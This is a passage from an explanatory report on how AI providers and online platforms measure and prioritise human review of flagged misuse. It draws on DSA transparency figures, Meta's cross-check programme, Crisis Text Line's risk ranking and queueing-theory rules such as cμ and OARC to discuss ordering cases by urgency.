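The Digital Services Act is the main source of comparable waiting times. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the reporting templates companies must use. For notices of illegal content, they must report the median number of hours between receiving a notice and acting on it. They may leave out notices they decided not to act on. They must also report medians for appeals and for orders from national authorities.

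These medians exclude detection time because they are measured from when the notice arrives. The templates also have no field for how long a company takes to act on misuse it finds itself. Companies must report only the number of such actions, sorted by type of harm, type of restriction and whether detection was automatic. AI providers find most misuse with their own software, so the law does not require them to report waiting times for the main way cases enter their review queues.

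Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, gives a median time to act on a notice of 9.2 hours, or 8.4 hours for notices from trusted flaggers. If a notice lists several items, Meta counts only the time until its first action. In Meta's example, it acts on one item within 24 hours and on the other within seven days, and counts the notice as taking 24 hours.

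Facebook received about 654,000 notices from users in those six months and removed or restricted content in response to about 127,000 of them, or 19%. If only removals and restrictions count as action, the median covers only that 19%. Waits for the other notices may have been much longer or much shorter.

INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* summarises a test in which the monitoring group digiQ reported illegal content as ordinary users would. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess these notices, more than 100 times Meta's own median of about nine hours, and platforms never assessed many of the notices. Meta's median is therefore a poor guide to how long Facebook takes to answer a report of hate speech, though both figures can be correct, because digiQ tested only hate speech and measured the time to an assessment, whatever its outcome.

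Companies may respond to notices quickly but poorly. TikTok assessed digiQ's notices in a median of half an hour and left nearly 80% of the content online, including incitement to violence. Companies also have trouble telling people what they decided. KPMG compared compliance audits for 2024/2025 and found that 43% of the reports contained a negative opinion on compliance with the duty to notify people promptly and explain how to challenge the decision.

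OpenAI publishes its medians in spreadsheets and explains how it calculates them in its cover letter for 2025. For a broad category such as the protection of minors, it takes the median of the subcategory medians, without weighting them by the number of notices. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 notices with a median of 100 hours, another has five with a median of two hours, and a third has two with a median of one hour. OpenAI's method gives two hours for the whole category, although the median for all 1,007 notices is close to 100 hours.

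OpenAI reports a median of between one and 30 minutes as "0 Hours", so readers can't tell a one-minute median from a 30-minute one. It also enters a zero where there was no activity, so readers have to check the number of notices to tell whether a zero means a fast response. It gives no time for a category with only one notice. The median for child protection also includes any notices that reporters wrongly filed under that heading.

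Anthropic's report has a narrower scope, covering only May to December 2025 and the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act. It also includes web addresses that an outside search company blocks on Anthropic's instructions, which is very different work from reviewing someone's conversations. Comparing its times with Facebook's would therefore reveal little about which company's reviewers are faster.

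Even large platforms that have filed such reports for years make basic mistakes. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports that eight of them filed using the common templates, for the second half of 2025, with the EU's Transparency Database. Platforms must submit an entry to the database for each moderation decision, so the two sources should agree. But YouTube reported 84 actions following notices from trusted flaggers and had one in the database, while LinkedIn reported 484 actions following ordinary notices and had 24,570.

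The study compared numbers of actions and did not check the median times. But a company that can't count its actions consistently may also calculate its median from the wrong set of cases. Platforms were also slow to file their decisions in the database, with a median delay of 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. These delays came after the decisions, which may themselves have been made much faster.

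The database does record when a user created the content and when the platform acted, which allows a measurement closer to latency. For Pinterest, Trujillo and colleagues found a median gap of 372 days between the two. Much of that time may have passed before anyone flagged the content, so the gap doesn't show that Pinterest's reviewers were slow. X reported making nearly every decision on the day the user created the content and without any automation, which the researchers considered implausible.

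The EU has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a class of service that must publish its figures at least every six months instead of once a year. OpenAI has four months from designation to comply with the additional rules, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*. The reporting templates are the same, however, so OpenAI will still not have to report how long a case waits after its own classifier flags a conversation.

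## Sorting cases into queues and levels of urgency

Two cases that reach a provider in the same minute can wait very different times, because software labels each one before anyone reads it. One label is the *harm category*, such as fraud, malware or violence. Another is the *severity level*, which reflects how bad the harm could be and how soon it could happen. Software also records the language of the conversation and any special skill a reviewer needs, such as a knowledge of chemistry. Together these labels determine which queue the case joins and its deadline. An invented provider might use these levels:

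| Level | Example | Open within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user says he is about to attack someone | 15 minutes |
| 2 | A fraud is still finding new victims | 4 hours |
| 3 | A user writes abusive messages to a colleague | 24 hours |
| 4 | A user produces fake product reviews | 5 days |

Suppose a man in Brazil tells a chatbot on a Friday evening that he is going to his ex-wife's house to hurt her. The harassment classifier flags the message, and the language detector mistakes his short message for Spanish. Software therefore assigns the case level 3 and sends it to the Spanish-language harassment queue. A reviewer opens it nine hours later, notices both mistakes and passes it to the Portuguese-speaking violence team. Two members of that team have been idle all night, but the case was in the wrong queue, so a bigger violence team would not have opened it any sooner.

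The transfer can cause further delay if the case joins the back of the new queue. It can also hide the first delay if the provider measures the wait from the time of the transfer.

Such mistakes can be common even when each label is fairly reliable. If software gets the category right 95% of the time, the severity 90%, the language 98% and the skill 95%, and the errors are independent, about one case in five has at least one wrong label. Many of these errors are harmless, such as a slightly wrong severity level on a spam case, but the dangerous ones put an urgent case in a slow queue.

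### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook had a fast process for reports about live video, but the reports of this video did not qualify for it, according to the company's account in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019).

The live broadcast of the Christchurch video lasted about 17 minutes. The first user report came 29 minutes after the video began, 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook gave priority to reports about videos that were still live, because emergency services might still be able to help. In 2018 it had extended this priority to videos that had been live within the past few hours, but so far only for reports of suicide. The first person to report the Christchurch video, and a number of people after them, chose other reasons,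 so Facebook handled their reports under different procedures.

Rosen does not say which reasons these people chose or how long their reports waited. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views, fewer than 200 of them during the broadcast.

Faster review could not have interrupted the broadcast, which was already over. It might have prevented some later views, but its effect on the spread of copies is harder to judge. A user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy before anyone alerted Facebook to the video. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after upload.

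The rule was flawed, though how much harm it did is less clear. Facebook treated suicide as a sign that someone might be in immediate danger, and a mass shooting is just as strong a sign. After the attack, the company began looking at which other categories should get accelerated review.

Adding categories one at a time would leave an AI provider with the same problem, because a threat to life can turn up in almost any queue. A blackmail case may involve a victim who is thinking of suicide, and a malware case may involve an attack on a hospital. A single fast lane for all categories is safer, with software checking every case for signs that someone could soon die or be seriously injured. The provider can still use the harm category to choose which specialist reads the case.

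Such a lane has to be selective. Facebook's automatic detection missed the Christchurch video. Part of Rosen's explanation was that software sensitive enough to catch it might also flag thousands of live-streamed video games, and reviewers could then miss the real attack among them.

### Machine ranking for people at risk of suicide

Facebook also used AI to find and prioritise videos that were likely to show suicidal or harmful acts, but Rosen gives no response times for them. More figures are available from Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. When the charity started in 2013, counsellors read all the waiting messages and decided by instinct whom to help first, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

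Crisis Text Line's first software for ranking conversations by urgency searched the opening messages for 50 words that staff had picked, including "die" and "suicide", and moved any match to the top of the queue. Its paper *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that this prioritised someone who wrote that they were not suicidal, but not someone who wrote that they were walking towards a bridge. The charity then replaced the list with a model trained on earlier conversations and the risk levels that counsellors recorded afterwards. In a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, the model raised 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and reduced the miss rate by 13%.

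The training data also showed that people had been poor at guessing which words signal high risk. Experience Magazine reports that "bridge" and the names of common painkillers were four times as likely to indicate high risk as the word "suicide". An AI provider that writes its own list of alarming words for its urgent queue would probably make similar mistakes.

A later version used neural networks and, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, identified 86% of people at severe and imminent risk in their first conversations. One evening in December 2017, a viral Instagram post brought in a record number of texters, including someone who had taken an overdose. The software moved that person's message to the top of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the person within an hour.

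High-risk texters to Crisis Text Line waited an average of 39 seconds during a surge around the 2016 US election. The charity's *Everybody Hurts 2020* (2020) puts the surge at four times the normal volume and its *Data Philosophy* puts it at eight, but both give the same waiting time. According to the 2020 report, the charity can serve 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes.

It is unclear whether that 94% includes people the model failed to recognise as high-risk. If it covers only those the model labelled correctly, and the model finds 86% of people at risk, then about 81% of people at risk reach a counsellor within five minutes through the fast lane. How long the rest wait depends on how busy the ordinary queue is. None of these accounts gives a comparable waiting time from before the ranking was introduced, so they don't show how much time it saved.

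Crisis Message Detector 1 picks out worrying messages from patients and passes them to clinicians. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that it cut waits from ten hours to under ten minutes. Reordering a queue can have an effect this large because urgent messages are a small part of the total. A change in staffing at the same time could explain some of the improvement, but hardly most of it.

According to the Chronicle, other texters at Crisis Text Line also waited less. This is more surprising, because putting some people first normally makes everyone else wait longer. The software probably made up for this by saving time that counsellors had spent reading the queue.

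### Updating the labels of waiting cases

Crisis Text Line's model read only a texter's opening messages. The charity planned to have it reassess the risk during the conversation, and expected this to detect suicide risk five to ten minutes before a counsellor would.

AI providers have a stronger reason to update the severity level of waiting cases, because a user may keep talking to the model for hours before anyone reviews the case. Someone first flagged for insults may later ask when a particular person leaves work. If software sets the severity level only when the case arrives, the case keeps its 24-hour deadline. The provider can avoid this by having software recalculate the level whenever the account gets a new flag or someone else reports it.

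Letting software raise a case's urgency level by itself is safer than letting it lower one. A user who describes an attack and then asks for help with a spreadsheet may be just as dangerous as before, even though the conversation's average score has fallen. Reviewers also need a quick way to correct a label, such as a button that sends a misrouted case to the fast lane without a form or a supervisor's agreement. The case should keep its original arrival time when it moves, so the hours it spent in the wrong queue still count towards its deadline.

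### How many false alarms a fast lane can take

Hospitals have faced this choice for much longer. An ambulance crew at a road accident must decide within minutes whether an injured person needs a major trauma centre or can go to an ordinary hospital. *Under-triage* means sending a seriously injured patient to the ordinary hospital, and *over-triage* means sending a patient to the trauma centre unnecessarily.

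The American College of Surgeons, which sets standards for trauma centres in the United States, has accepted an under-triage rate of up to about 5% and an over-triage rate of about 25% to 35%. It tolerates less under-triage because under-triage can lead to a patient's death, while over-triage uses up beds and specialists' time. Crisis Text Line's 86% detection rate is low by this standard, since it means under-triage of 14%.

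Queueing theory gives a rough estimate of how much waiting time over-triage adds. The reviewer in the earlier example can finish ten cases an hour and receives 9.5. If urgent cases get no priority, a case waits 114 minutes on average before the reviewer opens it. Suppose instead that the reviewer always takes urgent cases first, but finishes the current case before starting another.

| Share of cases labelled urgent | Average wait, urgent | Average wait, other |
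|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 minutes | 2 hours |
| 20% | 7 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 50% | 11 minutes | 3 hours 37 minutes |
| 90% | 39 minutes | 13 hours |

When software labels 20% of cases urgent instead of 5%, those cases wait only about a minute longer and the others about 20 minutes longer. An urgent case wrongly labeled ordinary waits more than two hours instead of a few minutes. A provider should therefore accept many false alarms if they help it find a few more real emergencies. This stops being true when most cases are labeled urgent. At 90%, the cases labeled urgent wait more than six times as long as at 5%, and an emergency that the software misses waits 13 hours.

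The hospital percentages do not carry over, because real threats are much rarer among flagged conversations than serious injuries are among accident victims. It is better to limit the size of the fast lane than its over-triage rate. Suppose a provider sends 1,081 cases a day to reviewers, as in the earlier example with a second-stage filter, and five involve a real threat to life. If the fast lane takes 100 cases and includes all five, its over-triage rate is 95%, nearly three times what the surgeons accept. But the lane holds only about 9% of the cases, so reviewers still reach the five emergencies quickly. With an over-triage rate of 35%, the lane could hold only seven or eight cases, and the provider's software would have to pick them almost perfectly to catch all five.

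Over-triage also causes a harm here that it doesn't cause in a hospital. A patient with a minor injury at a trauma centre gets a thorough examination, whereas a novelist whose case is put in the urgent queue has a private conversation read by a stranger. The novelist should suffer no further harm if the queue affects only how soon a person reads the case. If reviewers start to treat the urgent label as evidence, false alarms may lead to wrongful bans or police visits.

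### Cross-check and the cost of extra approvals

A correctly labelled case can still wait a long time if several people have to approve the decision. Meta built such a process, *cross-check*, for prominent users of Facebook and Instagram. When a user on its lists posted something that appeared to break the rules, Meta left the post up while staff reviewed it again. Meta wanted to avoid mistaken removals that would embarrass the company, offend business partners or silence journalists. The lists included about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, in October 2021, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*.

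The Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its content decisions, examined the programme and reported in December 2022. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* found that a post could go through as many as five reviews before Meta removed it:

1. Software or an ordinary reviewer finds a violation.
2. A regional team that knows the language and the country checks it.
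3. A central team with more discretion over the rules checks it again.
4. That team consults policy, legal and communications staff.
5. Senior leadership decides.

Most posts did not go through all five levels, but only the third level and above could order a removal. The regional team's target was 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the violation. A final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post spent 222 days in the queue.

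Meta told the Oversight Board that the posts with the longest waits were low in severity. It ranked posts by the rule they seemed to break, so possible hate speech came before possible spam. But when the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, the video stayed up for more than a day, and people viewed it 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed a backlog. The Board found it hard to understand why such a post, from an account with more than 100 million followers, had not gone to the front of the queue.

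Extra levels of review also made Meta less likely to remove a post. If a reviewer at any level found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up, so removal required every reviewer to agree. Suppose each reviewer mistakenly clears 10% of the posts that break the rules, and their mistakes are independent. With two further reviews after the first finding of a violation, 19% of those posts stay up, and with four, 34% do. The higher levels were also not always better informed, since the central team relied on the regional team for translations and local context.

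Meta had a different rule for posts that an algorithm selected for a second review, regardless of who wrote them. If nobody reviewed such a post within two to four days, software carried out the original decision. This limited the delay, but the default outcome fit the evidence poorly. Reviewers were overturning 70% to 80% of the decisions they did get to, so many of the removals that went ahead when time ran out were probably mistakes.

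After the Board's opinion, Meta promised firmer deadlines and an end to the backlog, and said it was already removing some extremely severe posts before the extra review. By mid-2023 it had cleared the backlog for users on its lists. The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023) gives Meta's figure that resolution time fell 96% for 90% of the cases created in the first half of the year, compared with the previous half. Such a fall would cut five days to about five hours. The figure excludes the other 10% of cases, which may well include the slowest.

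After clearing the backlog, Meta (2023) reported in November that two steps in its review, which now had three layers, could still delay enforcement by up to 24 hours. In these steps, staff consulted people elsewhere in the company to seek agreement before acting. Meta planned to use the steps less often. It had also rejected the Board's idea of covering posts with a notice while they awaited review, because users who saw the notice might delete the post and escape a penalty.

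Meta also gets second opinions through a system it calls Dynamic Multi Review. Several reviewers judge the same case and the majority decides, with more reviewers for posts that could do more harm or reach more people. Meta invested further in this system after consulting the Board about extending cross-check to more users, according to its *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2025). A majority rule lets reviewers work on a case at the same time, so a third opinion need not add another wait. It also prevents one mistaken reviewer from deciding the outcome alone.

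AI providers have their own reasons to add approvals. A wrongful ban can shut a business out of software it depends on, and a mistaken police report can put an innocent person in danger. But each approval by a different person may add another queue, as it did in the courier case. Microsoft's requirement that a manager approve access to the material may delay the start of the first review.

For threats to life, a provider could limit the process to two people. One could pause an account alone, and the second would have to approve anything harder to undo. The provider would need to staff both roles at all hours, or the second approval could take until morning. Lawyers and senior managers could review the decision afterwards. Where the rules require a manager's permission to read a conversation, the provider could grant it in advance for every case in the urgent queue and check the access logs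 the next day.

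## Choosing which case to review next

A case's labels determine which queue it joins, but several cases of the same level may be waiting there when a reviewer becomes free. Software usually gives each of these cases a number, called an *index*, and offers the reviewer the case with the highest index. Ordering rules differ in the factors they use to calculate the index.

Suppose four cases are waiting for one reviewer. The harm figures are in invented points. The harm from a real case continues until the reviewer finishes reviewing it.

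| Case | Probability that it is real | Harm per hour if real | Minutes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 20 | 10 |
| Threat of violence | 0.1 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Spam | 0.99 | 2 | 2 |
| Network intrusion | 0.4 | 300 | 30 |

### Order of arrival and order of probability

First come, first served needs no estimates. It is the best rule when software can't tell the cases apart and their harm per hour stays the same or rises as they wait, because the oldest case is then doing at least as much harm per hour as any other. When harm per hour falls with age, as with a post that people have stopped viewing, starting with the newest case can be better.

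Another simple rule is to review the case most likely to be a violation. LinkedIn adopted it for its moderation queues, and Social Media Today quotes the company as saying the rule cut the average time to catch violating content by about 60%. The rule finds the most violations in a fixed number of reviews. It also minimises harm if all real violations are equally harmful and all reviews take equally long, which may be roughly true of some kinds of post.

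In the example, however, ordering by probability puts spam first and the threat last. The four cases then cause about 191 points of expected harm before the reviewer finishes, the most of any of the 24 possible orders. A random order would average about 172.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes the same criticism of queues in which people check AI-generated answers for errors. It scores each answer by risk, severity, review cost, and how much a review could do about the error. Two queues with the same risk estimates and review budget can therefore leave different errors unreviewed. A provider also needs to consider how much a review could do, since it prevents little if the user has already done the damage and stopped.

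### The cμ rule

The *cμ rule* (pronounced "c-mu") ranks cases by how much harm each hour of review prevents. The *holding cost*, c, is the expected harm for each hour a case waits, calculated as the probability that the case is misuse multiplied by the harm per hour if it is. The *service rate*, μ, is one divided by the review time in hours. A case's rank depends on c times μ, which equals its expected harm per hour divided by its review time.

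| Case | c | μ | cμ | Harm in cμ order | Harm in probability order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 100 | 3 | 300 | 33 | 103 |
| Intrusion | 120 | 2 | 240 | 100 | 84 |
| Fraud | 18 | 6 | 108 | 18 | 4 |
| Spam | 2 | 30 | 59 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 153 | 191 |

The cμ order is exactly the reverse of the probability order, and total harm is about 20% lower.

The threat goes first even though the intrusion does more expected harm per hour. Reviewing the threat first delays the intrusion by 20 minutes and adds 40 points of expected harm, while reviewing the intrusion first delays the threat by 30 minutes and adds 50. The same comparison works for any two neighbouring cases in the queue, so swapping neighbours until no swap reduces expected harm produces the cμ order.

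The rule is optimal when each case does a constant amount of harm per hour. When harm grows as a case waits, a generalised version uses the current harm per hour and is close to optimal if reviewers have almost no spare time. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes a version Meta has used, which ranks posts by how fast their estimated harm is changing.

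The generalised rule can do badly when a case's harm hasn't started yet. In an invented example, a user has told the model that a fake investment site will open at 18:00. The case causes no harm before then and 500 points of harm an hour afterwards. Other cases in the queue are causing 100 points an hour now, and every review takes 20 minutes. The generalised rule gives the investment site an index of zero until 18:00, so as long as other cases are waiting, no reviewer opens it in time to prevent the fraud.

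Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule*, propose an index that looks ahead:

index = μ × E[c(t + X)]

Here c(t) is the harm per hour at age t, and X is a random look-ahead time that averages 1/(μ − λ) hours, where λ is the arrival rate for that kind of case. The same formula gives a single reviewer's average turnaround time, so the rule is based on roughly how harmful a case will be if it has to wait its turn. With two such cases arriving per hour, the look-ahead averages one hour and the investment site overtakes the other cases at about 16:25. With 2.5 per hour, it averages two hours and the site moves ahead at about 14:45. The rule performed best of those Li and colleagues simulated, but they do not prove that it is optimal.

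### Cases that end before anyone reviews them

Some misuse stops by itself, as when a spammer gives up or an intruder gets what they came for. If each case ends by itself at a rate of θ per hour, it lasts 1/θ hours on average and its expected remaining harm is c/θ. The *cμ/θ rule* ranks cases by this remaining harm, again divided by average review time. It is close to optimal for large, overloaded teams if harm per hour is constant and the chance that a case ends in the next hour doesn't depend on its age.

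The two rules can lead to completely different choices. Suppose the threat would last two hours on average, the intrusion five, and the fraud and spam 100 each.

| Case | Expected remaining harm | cμ/θ |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,800 | 10,800 |
| Spam | 198 | 5,940 |
| Intrusion | 600 | 1,200 |
| Threat | 200 | 600 |

If reviewers will reach all four cases today, the fraud case can wait an hour with a penalty of 18 points, and the cμ order is right. If they will never reach some of the cases, the penalty is 1,800 points for leaving out the fraud and only 200 for leaving out the threat. An admission rule such as BACID, which keeps cases out when the queue is long, should make the second situation rarer.

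But putting a threat of violence behind spam is plainly wrong. The mistake is in the numbers, which count harm for each hour the threat is open and nothing for the attack that may end it. Call centres have a similar problem with callers who hang up, because a lost customer costs more than the minutes spent on hold. Ata and Kaşıkaralar (2023), in *Dynamic Scheduling of a Multiclass Queue in the Halfin-Whitt Regime*, include this loss in the holding cost:

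c = h + θ × K

Here h is the ordinary holding cost per hour, and K is the one-off loss when a caller leaves without an answer. For the threat, h is 100 and θ is 0.5 per hour. If an attack would do 50,000 points of harm and the threat has a 10% chance of being real, K is 5,000. The threat's holding cost then rises from 100 to 2,600, and it goes first under both rules.

This is probably the simplest way to include irreversible harm in an index. A provider could also use it for a stolen database or a published intimate image, where most of the harm happens at once and a later ban can't undo it.

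### Old cases and fixed shares

Ranking by urgency can leave some cases waiting for ever, because a more urgent one may always arrive. Facebook considered a formula that prevents this in queues for reports that needed fast answers. Makhijani and colleagues tested it in their simulator:

p(t) = p_escalate + α × commit(t)

A classifier estimates p_escalate, the probability that a case will end in escalation. commit(t) grows with the time the case has waited, and α sets how much that time counts.

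Suppose commit(t) is the number of days waited and α is 0.5. A case with a 5% chance of escalation scores 0.8 after a day and a half and ranks ahead of a new case with a 70% chance. Every case ranks ahead of any that arrives more than two days after it. With an α of 0.1, that limit is ten days. In the simulation, a higher α reduced missed deadlines but lengthened the turnaround for cases that reviewers escalated.

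The formula only prevents newer cases from delaying an old one indefinitely. If cases arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, reviewers will still miss deadlines whatever the value of α. The formula also ignores how serious an escalation would be and how long the review takes. A provider could account for both by replacing p_escalate with the cμ index and increasing α to match the index's scale.

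Facebook faced a similar choice among groups of queues. In a strict ranking, reviewers who can work on several queues finish everything in the top one before starting the next, so the lower ones may get no attention. The alternative is to give each group a share of reviewers' time. Makhijani and colleagues compared the two approaches for 51 queues in three groups, A, B and C, where A and C held most of the valuable work. Under the strict ranking, reviewers took cases from A, then B, then C. When the groups shared reviewers' time, 60% of reviews went to A and C together, with A first, and 40% went to B.

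The strict ranking was better when there were few reviewers, because they spent nearly all their time on A. With more reviewers, the shares were better, because some reviewers got to C. That advantage probably came more from the strict ranking's order, which put B ahead of the more valuable C, than from the shares themselves. A strict order of A, C and B might have been better than both. But a provider can also get the order wrong in its own ranking, and fixed shares limit the damage.

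### When it pays to wait

The rules described so far use the best estimate of a case's harm at the moment a reviewer becomes free. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be better to wait to review a case until its harm becomes clearer.

In their example, which they last revised in November 2026, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and a reviewer can handle only one. If each period is an hour, an unreviewed text post does 2 points of harm an hour for five hours. An unreviewed video does 3 points in its first hour. Half of the videos then do no more harm, while the other half become popular and do 6 points an hour for four more hours. Nobody can tell which kind a video is until its second hour.

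The cμ rule chooses the new video because its current harm is higher, at 3 points against 2, and the cμ/θ rule chooses it because its expected remaining harm is higher, at 15 points against 10. Under either rule, the reviewer spends every hour on a new video and never reviews a text, so the texts do 10 points of harm per hour of operation. Half of the reviews are also wasted on videos that were about to become harmless.

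Gocmen and colleagues propose an index called Opportunity-adjusted Remaining Cost (OARC), which treats reviewing a case like buying skis. A skier can rent skis every day or buy them once, and someone who may quit tomorrow should probably rent for another day. Here, renting means accepting an hour of harm, and buying means using a review. The calculation has three steps.

1. Set a price, γ, for a review, because a reviewer who takes one case cannot take another. At a price of 9 points in the example, it would be worth reviewing every text and every popular video, or 1.5 cases an hour. At 11 it would be worth reviewing only the popular videos, half a case an hour. The right price is 10, where the reviewer has just enough time.
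2. Work out the lowest expected cost, V, of a case in each state it could be in. The provider can pay γ for a review now, or accept this hour's harm, c, and choose again in the next hour. V is the smaller of γ and c + F, where F is the expected V of the case an hour later.
3. Use c + F, the cost of not reviewing the case now, as the index, and open the case with the highest.

| Case | Harm this hour (c) | Expected cost afterwards (F) | Index |
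|---|---|---|---|
| Video that has just become popular | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| New text | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| New video | 3 | 5 | 8 |

A video that has just become popular would do another 18 points of harm after this hour if no one reviewed it, but a review next hour counts as only 10 points, so F is 10. A new video has an even chance of becoming popular, so its F is 5. The new text moves ahead of the new video because waiting an hour shows whether the video needs a review but reveals nothing about the text.

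With this order, every video does 3 points of harm in its first hour. Half of the reviews then go to popular videos and half to new texts, so half of the texts do their full 10 points of harm. Total harm is 8 points an hour instead of 10. Gocmen and colleagues prove that OARC approaches the best possible rule as an overloaded system grows, provided the platform knows how likely each change in a case is.

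Platforms do not know this exactly, so the researchers also tested a simpler version, HOARC. Its index is

probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, capped at γ)

The cap stops a small chance of enormous popularity from dominating the ranking, and it makes prediction easier. The typical error was about 0.4 million views with the cap and 1.9 million without it.

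They simulated HOARC with the real daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos and enough reviewers to check 1% to 20% of the queue. HOARC needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours than two existing rules to keep harmful views equally low. One rule ranks posts by recent views and the other by predicted remaining views, each multiplied by the probability of violation. With the same number of reviewers, HOARC reduced harmful views by at least 3.6%. The simulation used randomly generated probabilities of violation, and the advantage was weaker for simulated advertisements.

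It can also make sense for an AI provider to wait for more evidence, but only if the evidence will come soon and the harm in the meantime is small. For example, a user who asks for a network scan could be a security tester or an intruder, and the next few requests may show which. But if the scan has a one in 100 chance of causing 10,000 points of damage within the hour, c alone is 100 and the case should go ahead of everything in the example. OARC therefore handles sudden harm correctly if the provider includes it in c. A provider that leaves it out could lose a customer's data while waiting for more evidence.

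### When the label may be wrong

The harm per hour in these formulas usually comes from a case's category, which software has guessed. Treating that guess as certain can put the queue in the wrong order even when most guesses are right.

Suppose harassment does 40 points of harm an hour, fraud does 20, and both take ten minutes to review. A provider that trusts the labels will review harassment first. But only 60% of the cases labelled harassment are labelled correctly, and the rest are harmless banter, so these cases average 24 points an hour. Of the cases labelled fraud, 95% are fraud and 5% are threats of violence, which each do 1,000 points an hour and take 20 minutes to review. Cases labelled fraud therefore average 69 points an hour and take an average of ten and a half minutes to review, so they should have much higher priority.

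Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) call this the Pcμ rule in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*. It replaces the predicted category's harm and review time with averages over the true categories, weighted by how often each one ends up under that label. They prove that, if harm per hour keeps rising as a case waits, no other rule does better in the limit where reviewers are almost fully occupied.

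The researchers tested the rule in a simulated queue of real online comments, sorted into categories by whether they were toxic and which group they mentioned. An ideal scheduler that knew the true categories had the lowest cost. The Pcμ rule closed about 30% of the gap between that cost and the cost of treating the labels as correct. It also did better than a reinforcement-learning system, which learns an ordering by trial and error, even when that system used the best of the 672 settings the researchers tried.

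Lee and colleagues also found that classifiers with similar accuracy could differ by 15% to 20% in queueing cost, and that a less accurate classifier sometimes had a lower one. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, although only some mistakes delay urgent cases. A provider should therefore compare classifiers by the delays they cause in its own queue.

The weights have to come from cases whose true category someone has checked. If reviewers have mostly seen high-scoring cases, the provider will know little about threats that were mistakenly given milder labels, which are the mistakes that matter most. Checking a random sample of cases from each label would help.

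### No agreed measure of harm

Social media companies can put a number on c because they count views. Meta (2024) names severity, the speed at which people share a post, and the likelihood of a violation as its three main factors. The system that Avadhanula and colleagues describe measures the value of removing a post as

(predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant ensures that a severe post counts even if few people are likely to see it. Views are an imperfect measure of harm, but a company can later check its predictions against the actual number of views. According to Gocmen and colleagues, YouTube and Snapchat also judge their moderation by views of violating content.

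View counts are little help with private conversations, so providers have to rank those cases by severity alone. They have no agreed unit for measuring it. Fraud mostly causes financial loss, an attack causes death and injury, and an intrusion may expose data whose value nobody knows. A provider also rarely learns what happened after a conversation, so it can't easily correct a bad estimate of severity.

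The ranking depends heavily on these estimates. In the first example, the threat goes first only if the provider estimates its harm at more than 800 points an hour. Below 800 it falls behind the intrusion, below 360 behind the fraud, and below 198 behind the spam. Two sensible people could easily disagree by a factor of five about how bad a threat is, which is enough to move it from first to last.

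People who share a queue still disagree about what to review first. Volunteer moderators on Reddit often decide for themselves which reports to handle first, and *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) found that they used many different strategies, depending on their goals and values. Some put reports from people ahead of anything software had flagged. One advised new moderators to start with users' reports but started with the posts that software had flagged. If a provider lets reviewers choose their cases without setting shared criteria, each reviewer will use their own.

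A provider could start by showing experienced reviewers pairs of past cases and asking which they would want opened first. Enough of these choices would give a rough scale and show where reviewers disagree. The provider could also avoid the hardest comparisons by always reviewing threats to life first and using the cμ rule only among cases of the same severity level. The order within each level would depend on comparisons between similar harms, which are easier to make. But a very doubtful threat to life would still be reviewed before a large and certain fraud.

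### Rare catastrophes

Multiplying probability by harm works poorly when the probability is tiny and the harm enormous. Suppose a provider's software flags 500 questions a day about dangerous pathogens and gives each a one in 100,000 chance of being part of a real plot. Such a plot would do 100 million points of harm an hour, so each question has an expected harm of 1,000 points an hour, ten times that of the threat. At 20 minutes each, the questions would take 167 hours of review a day. Reviewers have only 90 hours in the earlier example with a second-stage filter, so they would review nothing else.

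If the true chance is one in ten million, the same questions should be reviewed after the spam. The provider would expect one real plot every 200 days at the first estimate and one every 55 years at the second, so finding out which estimate is closer could take years of reviews, even if reviewers recognised every plot they saw.

Viral posts pose a milder version of this problem. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates hate speech review and ranks posts using the logarithm of engagement, so that a few viral posts do not crowd out worse ones with smaller audiences. Applying a logarithm to severity would be a mistake here. On a base-ten scale, a catastrophe worth 100 million points would score 8 and a single threat worth 1,000 points would score 3, so the catastrophe would count as less than three times as bad.

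Reserving a fixed share of review time for possible catastrophes is safer. If the provider reserves 10% of its 90 hours, specialists can read 27 of the 500 questions a day, choosing the most worrying by comparing the questions with one another. Then these questions can't fill the whole queue if the estimated probability is 100 times too high, and some still get read if it is 100 times too low. Somebody still has to choose the 10%, but they do so openly as a staffing decision, instead of letting the share depend on a probability that nobody can check.

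### Users who learn the rule

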